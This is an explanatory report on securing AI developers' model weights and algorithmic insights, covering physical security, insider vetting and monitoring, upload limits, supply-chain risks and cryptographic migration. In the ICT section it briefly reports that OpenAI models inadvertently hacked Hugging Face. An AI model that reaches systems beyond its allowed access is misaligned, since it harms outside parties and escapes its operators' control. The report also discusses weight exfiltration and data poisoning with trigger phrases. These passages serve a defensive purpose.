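Employers rarely control the places where staff use work devices outside the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that attackers may break into an employee's home, steal a laptop in a public place, or use false pretences to reach one in a hotel room. Countries often access travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. An attacker may need only a few minutes alone with a laptop to install something, and a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives advanced access costs as little as $180.

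The most reliable control for travel is to leave sensitive material behind. A company can lend travellers a nearly empty laptop, tell them to carry their own cables, and inspect or wipe the machine when it returns. Disk encryption helps protect a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it can't stop a train passenger from reading an internal document over a researcher's shoulder.

At home, staff can at least lock their laptops away and work in a room that outsiders can't see into. Beyond that, the employer's main decision is what work to allow there. RAND's level 4 permits remote access to insights only from a small set of approved office locations, which would rule out most homes.

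### Inspection and disposal of equipment

Devices also need protection before and after their working lives. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for periodic deep inspections of the most sensitive devices. Inspectors check the firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine) and sometimes take the hardware apart to look for hidden radios, storage or keyloggers. Taking apart every machine would be impractical, so an organisation has to pick a sample and should keep staff from knowing which devices are next.

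Disposal starts at level 2, because a discarded drive may still hold everything ever saved on it. Staff can overwrite the data, shred the drive, or destroy the encryption key so that nobody can read what remains. They also need a record that tracks each drive by serial number from the rack to the shredder. Without that record, nobody can tell a missing drive from a destroyed one. In one case, a civilian contractor for the US Navy removed and resold computer equipment associated with sensitive systems, including hard drives.

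Broken equipment needs the same care. A specialist may still be able to recover data from a failed drive, so returning it to the manufacturer under warranty can take confidential data off site.

### Shielding against sound and radio

Computers give off faint radio signals, light and sound as they work, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from these emissions. These side-channel attacks date back at least to the Second World War, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the attacks have become substantially cheaper.

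Signals that leak from equipment are far too slow a channel for stealing weights directly. At one bit per second, for example, an attacker would need about 250,000 years to capture a terabyte of weights, but just over four minutes to capture a 256-bit encryption key. Shielding around a server therefore protects the weights mainly by protecting the keys that unlock them. In a meeting room, where a few spoken sentences may be the whole secret, shielding protects the secret directly.

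Radio shielding, often called a Faraday cage, surrounds a room or rack with conductive material. It keeps in signals from both the equipment and any hidden transmitter, as long as the door is shut and the cables don't carry signals through the wall. To prevent eavesdropping, a company can build acoustically isolated rooms and add masking noise to the windows so that nobody can pick up speech from the glass. A recorder that stores sound still works in a shielded room, so the company also has to exclude outside devices and search people as they leave.

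### Physical measures by security level

The table lists physical measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at the three highest levels for protecting algorithmic insights (ISL3 to ISL5). Their list covers only measures that go beyond RAND's 2024 benchmarks for model weights, which already include general physical controls.

| Level | Buildings and rooms | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|---|
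| ISL3 | No view of sensitive work through windows; clear desks | Deep inspections; secure erasure; no USB drives without a controlled exception | Random spot checks of workspaces |
| ISL4 | Perimeter intrusion sensors; sound-isolated rooms; window masking; radio shielding | Tamper sensors on racks; monitoring for hidden transmitters; privacy filters on screens; early replacement of hardware | Biometric entry to high-risk zones; no outside devices; exit searches |
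| ISL5 | The US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive material | Two people for every transfer between separated compartments | No remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

The biggest increase is from ISL3 to ISL4. Under physical and environmental security, ISL3 adds only the measure about windows, while ISL4 adds seven measures. A company can fit window film in a week, but shielding a floor may require rebuilding it.

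RAND's experts disagreed over costly physical measures, including shielded rooms, soundproofing and side-channel protection. Most intelligence specialists favoured them, but some cybersecurity specialists were doubtful.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each group has seen. Intelligence officers know of operations that never became public, so they may have better evidence, but they can't share it. They may also overrate methods their own agencies specialise in. The panel was too small to settle the matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 20 workshop participants, only one of them with expertise in radio-frequency attacks, the field that matters most for deciding whether to shield a room.

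The case for shielding depends on the attacker and the asset. A company that only expects criminals has easier routes to close first. Soundproofing one room is also pointless if the same people continue the conversation in the canteen. If a developer expects a state to target a technique that someone could explain in a minute, the intelligence officers' view seems stronger, because ICT security can't stop a microphone from picking up a conversation. Such a developer could start with one or two shielded meeting rooms rather than a whole building, and make staff use them for the few subjects that warrant it.

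### Signs of failure

Physical controls often fail in ways that anyone walking through the building can see. Staff wedge a door open because the badge reader is slow. Someone lends a badge to a colleague who left theirs at home, and the entry record shows the wrong person. A receptionist recognises a regular contractor and waves them through without signing them in.

Each habit leaves traces that a security team can look for. Door sensors can record how often and how long doors stay open. A badge used to enter twice with no exit in between suggests that two people are sharing it or that its holder followed a colleague out without scanning it. Camera footage from a sample of days can show visitors who don't appear in the log. If someone opened a rack without a maintenance request, that needs an explanation the same day.

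Small lapses can undo an expensive design. If staff at the invented site propped open the fence gate and the building door, and this silenced the alarms on both, the first warning would come at the cage, and the guards would arrive 60 seconds too late. Telling staff off may stop the habit for a while, but if they prop doors open because the badge reader takes ten seconds to respond, the company probably needs a faster reader.

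## Personnel security: hiring, monitoring and departure

Fences and locked cages do little to stop insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or whom someone else uses to get in. Insiders can be executives, temporary staff or contractors as well as permanent employees. Personnel security starts before someone joins and continues for some time after they leave.

Two leading AI developers may have weak personnel security. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Each level covers every security domain, so these results don't establish that vetting or staff monitoring fell short.

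### Why the experts put people first

The experts at RAND's 2025 workshop ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets through people) first. This ranking applied to the category as a whole, not to the methods within it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the main methods work. A recruiter may pay an employee, or find one who is already angry with the company or committed to a cause. In extortion, the recruiter often creates the threat by persuading an employee to break a rule that seems minor, then saying it was a serious offence and threatening to report it unless the employee keeps helping. A planted candidate works for the adversary before applying, and a state may train such people long before it picks a company to target. In elicitation, the adversary steers a friendly conversation so that an employee gives away a technique without noticing.

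These methods work well for obtaining algorithmic insights because a valuable technique can be explained in one conversation. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. The experts also thought that attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states, could easily exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures. For example, a researcher who talks about work at a conference dinner can give a secret to a listener with no technical skill.

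Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, so the ranking doesn't just reflect specialists promoting their own field. Agreement was also much broader than on shielded rooms. But most of those who agreed were judging a field outside their own.

### Personnel measures by level

The table lists the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level to protect insights. Level 1 adds only a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that explicitly covers insights.

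| Level | Hiring | Employment | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Nothing new | Security training; protection for staff who report concerns | Formal exit procedure |
| ISL3 | Background screening for relevant roles | Random spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour | Nothing new |
| ISL4 | Nothing new | Insider-risk surveillance; reporting of relationships; approval for foreign travel; compulsory holidays and job rotation; review of publications and social media; remote work only from approved sites; searches on leaving secure areas | Nothing new |
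| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check | No remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly living quarters on site | Nothing new |

Most of the additions apply to existing employees, which makes sense because a company sees an applicant for a few weeks and an employee for years. But a company below level 3 shouldn't take the table as a reason to skip checks on applicants. Confirming someone's identity costs little, and an applicant with a false identity can do as much harm at a small developer as at a large one.

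### False applicants

Constantin reports that, in the filing for its 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so a warning about what could happen is weak evidence. The sentence about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened. The sentence does not specify how many there were, who sent them or whether any were hired.

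Remote hiring makes this fraud easier. An applicant can use a stolen identity, have a more skilled person take the interview, and give the address of a helper who receives the company laptop and keeps it online. US prosecutors have described arrangements like this in cases involving North Korean IT workers.

An employer can interrupt the scheme at several points. Staff can meet each candidate in person before the job starts and check that the face matches both the passport and the person interviewed. New employees can collect their laptops at an office. Recruiters can call previous employers on a number they found themselves, because a number on the CV may belong to an accomplice.

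Identity checks establish only that applicants are who they claim to be. A planted candidate can pass them all by applying under her own name, with a real degree and honest references. Suitability screening looks for problems such as undisclosed business interests, unexplained gaps in employment or serious debts, but it may also find nothing if the adversary has prepared the candidate well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that planted operatives are hard to detect, and at level 4 they rely mainly on compartments, which limit what any one employee can reach.

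### What an employer may lawfully check

Employers can generally confirm a person's identity, right to work, qualifications and employment history. Which further checks they can make depends on the country and, in the United States, on the state.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. In California, most employers cannot ask about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional job offer, and they generally cannot demand access to personal social media accounts. The European Union's data protection law requires a legal basis for each check and forbids collecting more data than is necessary for the check's purpose. It allows employers to process criminal records only where EU or national law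 authorises it.

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), mentions security officers' advice that AI companies examine backgrounds, social ties and finances, and even use lie detectors. The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act, however, bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff. It has a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, when the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect the person.

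US law forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and most employers cannot reserve a job for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules complicate this, because showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A company may therefore have to ask about nationality for some roles, but that doesn't entitle it to turn away foreign applicants for other roles.

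### Where government clearance comes in

In the US, a government agency, not the employer, decides whether to grant a security clearance, after an investigation that can draw on records closed to private employers. Clearance normally requires US citizenship and a need to see classified information, and the company must have a government sponsor. An engineer who works only on an unclassified training technique usually could not get a clearance, even if the technique is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

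This is an obstacle for any developer aiming for level 5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for cleared staff or an equivalent process. A company can hire people who already hold clearances, but there are too few of them to staff a research laboratory. It can also commission deeper private checks, but these can't draw on government records. The remaining option is for the government to start vetting people for access to sensitive AI work. *AI Security Priorities* includes such vetting among the mechanisms that governments and companies should build together, although its experts didn't rate it among their top ten priorities.

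### Access that fits the job

After hiring someone, a company has to decide what that person can access. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for role-based access, so that an engineer who serves the model to customers cannot open the training team's files by default.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and former employees worried that anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton,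 2026) think AI companies in general need tighter limits on what staff can access.

Access also tends to build up over time. A researcher who moves from training to data curation asks for the new permissions she needs, but has no reason to ask anyone to remove the old ones. After three moves, she may have more access than her manager. Companies can prevent this by treating each transfer as a departure from the old team, and by having team leaders confirm their teams' access lists every few months.

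Contractors need the same treatment, with some additions. The agency that employs a contractor often does the screening, so the contract should state which checks the agency must carry out and let the customer see proof. It should also forbid the agency from sending a substitute without notice, because the customer might otherwise admit someone unvetted. Contractors' badges and accounts should expire on the contract's end date, so that access stops even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

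### Continued assessment

Background checks go out of date as people's circumstances change. A company can repeat some of them, but managers and colleagues are often better able to notice when something is wrong. Employees with problems such as debt often need help rather than investigation. An employee who can get a loan or counselling through work has less reason to take a bribe.

At level 3, monitoring software models each user's normal behaviour on the company's systems and flags deviations, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a first visit to another team's files. At level 4, the security team also combines data on building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and both the content and the pattern of communications for staff who handle critical insights.

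Compulsory holidays at level 4 can expose an administrator who has been hiding unauthorised transfers, because a colleague has to take over for a fortnight and may notice them. Banks have long used this control against fraud, and it doesn't require anybody to read private messages.

AI companies have been hiring people to run such programmes. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

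| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to look for risks among its employees, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

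OpenAI has also raised its requirements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 it advertised for one with at least three years' experience, 虎嗅网 reports. Its 2026 advertisement for a senior investigator asks for eight years and a US security clearance. The investigator will combine system logs, access records, forensic evidence and interviews, and work with the personnel, legal and IT departments.

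Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit insiders, and few software engineers do. But they come from agencies whose staff accept intrusive checks as a condition of the job. A private company has fewer legal powers, and its employees haven't agreed to such checks, so its lawyers and personnel department should have a say in each investigation.

### Thirty false alarms for every three insiders

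Even accurate monitoring mostly flags innocent people, because malicious insiders are rare. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, three of them malicious, and its monitoring catches 90 percent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 30 innocent people and two or three malicious insiders.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
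| Insiders | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 2,967 | 2,997 |
| **Total** | **about 33** | **about 2,967** | **3,000** |

The monitoring flags about 33 people on average, of whom about three are insiders. A flagged employee therefore has roughly a one in twelve chance of being an insider, even though the monitoring could be described as 90 or 99 percent accurate. A company that suspended everyone it flagged would punish about 11 innocent people for each insider it caught.

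An alert should therefore start a quiet review. An analyst can first look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, a deadline or an approved trip, without telling the employee's manager. If nothing explains the alert, a second reviewer can examine different evidence. Suppose this review clears 90 percent of the innocent people and wrongly clears 10 percent of the insiders. About three innocent people and 2.4 insiders would remain. Nearly half of the people still under suspicion would then be insiders, which would make an interview much easier to justify.

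The benefit of a second reviewer depends on that reviewer using separate evidence. If both reviewers look at the same download log, an innocent researcher who copied a large dataset for work will look suspicious to both.

Repetition makes the problem worse. If the 1 percent rate applies each month, the company will get about 360 false alerts a year. If the errors are independent from month to month, about one innocent employee in nine will be flagged at least once. People who learn they were flagged may resent it, and resentment is one thing recruiters look for.

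The company can reduce false alerts by monitoring fewer people. If only 300 staff can reach the most valuable secrets and all three insiders are among them, the same monitoring produces about three false alerts and 2.7 correct ones. Tight access rules therefore make each alert more likely to be correct, and they also limit what an insider can steal.

A lack of alerts is not reassuring. A company with three insiders and a 90 percent chance of catching each has a 27 percent chance of missing at least one. In practice, the company won't know its catch rate, because it never hears about most of the insiders it misses.

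### Reporting outside approaches

Monitoring software cannot detect a conversation in a bar, so the company depends on employees to report suspicious approaches. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets, according to Ma. It may start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. O'Neill's warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive work, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep things secret.

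AI researchers receive many genuine job offers, which makes it hard to write a rule for reporting suspicious ones. In the OpenAI recording case, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with the engineer and wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia, AsiaOne reports. From the outside, that could look like ordinary recruitment. If a company asks for reports of every recruiter's message, staff will soon stop doing so. It would do better to ask for reports of approaches with specific features, such as questions about the current employer's methods, payment for "consulting" on unpublished work, or links to a foreign government.

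Extortion works because the victim is afraid to admit an early mistake, so how the company treats the first person who reports one matters a great deal. If an employee can tell the security team that she sent someone an internal document, and expect help rather than dismissal, the recruiter loses most of his leverage over her. A complete amnesty would go too far, since a malicious insider could use it as cover, but the company can say that prompt reporting will count strongly in an employee's favour.

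Executives are the hardest cases. O'Neill warns that an executive who has grown attached to someone may refuse to listen to the security team's concerns. He recommends giving other people a way to intervene. For example, the head of security could go directly to the board, since few employees will investigate the person who sets their pay.

### Departure

At level 2, the company follows a formal exit procedure when an employee or contractor leaves. It cancels their access to systems and buildings, collects devices and storage, gets confirmation that no company data remains in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations.

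Closing accounts promptly matters most when the departure is hostile. If the company dismisses someone at ten and closes their accounts at five, that person has seven hours to copy files. When someone resigns, the risky period may begin before they give notice, so the security team should review several weeks of earlier downloads as well as monitor the notice period. The team also has to change any shared passwords and keys the person knew, because these still work after the person's own accounts are closed.

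Former employees still remember secret techniques after they leave. They may take one to a competitor out of ambition or principle, or because they don't realise it is secret. An NDA that covers "all confidential information" gives them little guidance. At the exit interview, the company can name the subjects they must not discuss and give them a contact for later questions. It should also make clear that the NDA doesn't stop them from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities.

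Courts in California, where many AI companies have their offices, do not enforce most agreements that bar former staff from joining a competitor. A company there has to rely instead on trade secret law, which protects particular information but lets people use their general skills. The two are hard to separate when a researcher's skill consists largely of knowing which experiments failed.

### Objections to vetting and monitoring

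Critics worry that vetting will become discrimination by nationality. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would make this distinction by rule, limiting access to people within one country's clearance system and excluding foreign staff from routine sharing. Lower levels can have a similar result without any such rule. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 employees visit family in a country on the high-risk list, and that these trips raise their false alarm rate from 1 to 4 percent. They would trigger 12 false alerts and the other 2,700 staff about 27, so a tenth of the workforce would account for almost a third of the false alerts.

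A company can reduce the unfairness by basing checks on access and conduct, applying them to everyone in the same role, and comparing false alarm rates between groups. These steps also improve security, because a team that spends its time on people with foreign relatives will have less time for a citizen in debt. They don't answer the objection at level 5, where the exclusion is deliberate. To justify that exclusion, a developer would need strong evidence that a state was targeting a particular secret, and should limit the exclusion to that secret.

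The privacy objection is strongest against level 4, where the company examines the content of communications. Defenders can reply that the programme covers only staff who handle critical insights, and that those staff can choose other work. That reply is fair only if the company tells staff what it collects, limits monitoring to work systems where possible, and deletes records of false alerts. Some useful controls, such as narrow access and compulsory holidays, intrude much less, so it makes sense to start with them.

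Vetting may also make recruitment harder. Anthropic listed US immigration policy as a risk factor in its filing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. The warning did not concern vetting, but a citizens-only rule would also hurt a company that worries about losing foreign researchers. Vetting can also cause delays, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. One compromise is to let new staff start on less sensitive work while the deeper checks continue, and to reserve the strictest vetting for a few roles.

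Vetting misses people whom an adversary recruits later. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, passed the bureau's checks and then spied on and off for more than 20 years, and a private company's checks are usually weaker than the government's. Vetting is still useful because it stops some false applicants and forces an adversary to put more effort into the others. But a company also depends on noticing changes in employees after hiring and on making sure that no single employee can reach everything.

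## ICT security: computers, networks and software

Most limits on what an employee can access are computer settings, which ICT security staff maintain. An AI developer needs the same basic controls as a bank or a hospital, plus some extra ones to protect its model weights.

### The ordinary controls

Many break-ins start with an attacker logging in as someone else. RAND cites an analysis in which the 1,000 most common passwords made up 6 percent of all passwords. If 3,000 employees chose passwords the same way and nothing stopped repeated guesses, an attacker who tried those 1,000 passwords on every account would get into about 180 of them.

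A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, stops this kind of guessing. It doesn't stop a fake login page that passes both the password and the code to the real site, and criminals can rent a service that does this for $400 a month. Hardware security keys are much harder to fool because the key's response works only for the web address that requested it, so a response given to the fake page is useless on the real one. RAND's level 2 calls for these keys for sensitive interactions with the weights.

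Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its work requires. This applies to programs and access links as well as people. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token, a string of characters that opens a storage account, covered more files than intended. The data included passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

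Network separation stops an intruder who gets into one part of a company's network from reaching the rest. In the Target breach, attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach consumer data. An AI developer has a similar contractor for its cooling system, which has no need to connect to the network that holds the model weights.

The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which means no connection to outside networks, but data can still cross it. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for it, and researchers have identified 17 families of malware that crossed air gaps on USB devices.

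Developers now also have to contain their own AI systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. An AI agent that runs code should therefore have its own account with narrow permissions, and a test environment should block connections that the test doesn't need.

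Logging records who did what and when. Logs belong on a separate system, because an intruder who controls a server can erase the records on it. Someone also has to read the logs, or at least write rules that raise an alert when, for example, an account copies ten times its usual amount of data.

RAND's experts disagreed on many points, but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic infrastructure is important. At level 1, RAND advises companies to use established security products, because a small team that builds its own is more likely to add flaws than remove them.

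### Few copies, and few ways to reach them

Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. If a 60-day run saved a checkpoint every hour, it would leave 1,440 files. The early ones would be of little use to a thief, but the 168 from the last week might be almost as useful as the finished model. A developer needs a rule for deleting most of them and a search for any that were missed.

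Encryption protects the remaining copies only as well as the company protects the keys. RAND's level 2 requires all keys to be kept in a key management system, which stores them separately and records their use. Level 5 also forbids any way to recover a lost key. This removes a route that thieves could exploit, but a mistake could then destroy the company's own access to its model.

Most staff who use the weights don't need to read the file that contains them. A researcher who wants to run the model on 10,000 questions, or train it further on a new dataset, can send the job to a program on the server and get the results back while the weights stay where they are. At level 3, RAND requires such interfaces to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside code as possible. RAND quotes Mark Dowd, a security researcher, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface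 is the vulnerability". A program that accepts three kinds of request is also much easier to check than one that lets users run any command.

RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Narrow interfaces make the dispute less important, because a hundred researchers who can only submit jobs may pose less risk than ten who can copy the weights.

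The table condenses RAND's cumulative benchmarks for storing and reaching weights.

| Level | Storage | Access | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Inside the company, with best-effort encryption | Access controls and a log | Not specified |
| SL2 | Only on servers; keys in a management system | Hardware security keys; monitoring of copies | Not specified |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices | Copy-resistant interfaces; approval by more than one person | 2 |
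| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output | Special hardware for every external interface | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Very few external connections | 8 |

The number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days, which are flaws that the software's supplier doesn't yet know about. Two layers may stop someone with two zero-days, but probably not someone with fifty. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from the view that level 3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

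Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Before the key management system releases a key, the chip has to prove which software it is running. As a result, an administrator who controls the server can't simply read the weights from its memory. The experts strongly favoured this technology, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not ready for production.

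Customers also have an interface to the weights, since each answer contains a little information about them. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to extract one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether an attacker could extract a whole model this way, and their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Level 3 limits how many queries one set of credentials can make, but this helps less if an attacker can open thousands of accounts.

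### Limits on uploads

An upload limit caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The time a file takes to leave is its size divided by the speed of the link.

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Ten megabytes of source code | 80 million | 0.008 seconds | 80 seconds |
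| A technique described in 1,000 characters | 8,000 | Under a millionth of a second | 0.008 seconds |

The 93 days help only if someone notices the theft before they are over. The figure also assumes that the thief doesn't compress the file. By rounding each number from 16 bits to 4, the thief gets a slightly worse model in a quarter of the time, about 23 days. If ten servers each have their own 1 megabit limit and the thief uses them all, copying the full file takes about nine days. The limit therefore has to cover the total data leaving all the servers, and RAND wants hardware to enforce it because an intruder who controls a server could switch off a software limit.

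RAND describes a "heated debate" over these limits. Some experts considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both sides could be right about different systems. As a rough estimate, suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. A 1 megabit link can then serve about 600 users at once, which is plenty for a research team. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief using 1 percent of that capacity could steal a terabyte in about six days, and users might not notice any slowdown.

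Strict limits therefore suit storage, training and research systems best. For a large public service, the developer also needs other controls, such as a filter that lets through only text of a plausible length.

No practical bandwidth limit is low enough to protect a training technique. To hold back a 1,000-character note for one hour, the company would have to slow the link to about two bits a second, which is too slow for anyone to work on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a technique can also leak in conversation, and RAND says an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. The useful control for these assets is to limit who learns them.

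### Machine-learning software and its suppliers

AI developers build on a lot of code that other people wrote. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, depends on many smaller packages, which may depend on others. RAND warns that developers can't assume that even core tools from trusted organisations are secure, partly because the field moves fast and often uses unaudited components.

In December 2022, an attacker put a malicious package on a public code repository under the name of a component that PyTorch's test version needed. Computers that installed the test version downloaded the malicious package, which extracted sensitive data from them. The attacker didn't have to break into any of the victims' networks, which helps explain why the experts at RAND's 2025 workshop thought that even an amateur could tamper with outside software.

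Other attacks exploit unintentional flaws. Flaws in Ray, a system that many AI companies use to spread work across computers, let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A flaw in some graphics chips, revealed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory. This is a particular risk for developers who share rented machines with strangers.

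Model files need checking as well. Files in some common formats can run code when opened, so a researcher who downloads a free model to compare with her own may also install malicious software. Formats that hold only numbers remove this risk. The company can also open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that has no access to the company's own weights.

A developer can keep an inventory of every component, store approved versions on an internal server, and refuse packages whose contents don't match the approved copy. At level 4, RAND also asks for a tamper-resistant record of how each piece of software was built.

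Guarding against malicious software releases can conflict with prompt patching. If a company waits two weeks before installing any new release, other users may discover a malicious one first, but known flaws stay unpatched for those two weeks. One solution is to review urgent security fixes within hours and delay all other releases.

Hardware is harder than software for a weak attacker to tamper with, because tampering usually requires access to a factory, a warehouse or a delivery, but it is also harder for the buyer to inspect. RAND's level 5 requires hardware to come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. Few AI developers could meet this condition for their chips, because few firms make the most advanced ones and a buyer who distrusts its supplier may have no other supplier to turn to.

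### Protecting weights and data from alteration

An intruder who can write to the weights file can change the model's behaviour without stealing anything. The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. If someone alters a single number in the weights, the fingerprint changes.

The developer computes a hash of the model's weights when training ends, signs it digitally and stores it on a different system. Each server recomputes the hash before loading the model and runs it only if the hashes match. An attacker who can alter both the weights and the signed record defeats this check, so different people should administer the two systems. Later training changes the hash, so every new version needs its own approval.

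The same method protects training data after collection. Staff can record where each batch came from, compute its hash and limit who may change it. But a hash can't show whether the data was already poisoned when it arrived. To find poisoned data, staff have to filter the data and test the model, and they can't test every possible trigger phrase. Good records at least let the developer trace the bad documents later, remove them and retrain.

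### Patching in 2026

According to RAND, almost 30,000 critical software flaws entered public records between July 2013 and July 2023, or about eight a day. Many of these let an outsider take control of a system. Attackers are known to exploit far fewer; one public database listed at least 186 exploited flaws from 2022.

No company runs all the affected software, but a large developer may still have more patches than it can test and install promptly. The gap between the two numbers is a reason to start with flaws that attackers already use, especially on machines that face the internet or lead to the weights. But the list of 186 includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it is a poor guide to what a state might be doing undetected.

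Organisations need to install patches quickly because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the supplier fixed. RAND cites flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products as an example of the kind that attackers exploit within days of a patch. AI tools that find flaws can probably shorten this interval further. In August 2026, OpenAI, AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell defences against such attacks, but the July break-in at Hugging Face supports their concern.

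Old flaws remain dangerous too. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's supplier had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. LastPass's patching reports would not have covered that machine.

Long training runs give AI developers a particular reason to delay security patches, because installing them can mean restarting thousands of chips weeks into a run. A developer can plan for this by keeping spare servers and updating a few machines at a time, or by installing patches when the run stops to save a checkpoint. It can also remove software that the training machines don't need, which leaves fewer programs to patch.

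Patching does not protect against zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch yet. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider discovering it. AI may shorten that time by finding old flaws sooner, but for now an AI developer should assume that a capable attacker knows of several zero-days.

### Replacing weak cryptography

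On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that secures internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't fix them and users will have to switch algorithms. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They had told the US government before the announcement. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies had said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

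NIST, the US standards agency, has already published replacement algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. These post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), both companies also joined six other large technology companies in supporting the government's call for a faster transition.

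Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that people are confusing the undisclosed findings with papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. The joint statement confirms that the two are unrelated.

NIST's new standards replace public-key cryptography, so that is probably where the weaknesses are. An AI developer depends on both main uses of public-key cryptography, which are to let two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and to let a computer check the digital signature on a software update.

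For the first use, the danger begins before anyone can break the encryption. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could decrypt later. If a developer takes one year to migrate and its secrets must last for three, the old encryption must hold for four years from now to protect what the developer sends on the last day before the change. Links that carry weights between data centres should therefore migrate early, while those that carry only techniques rivals will rediscover in a month can wait.

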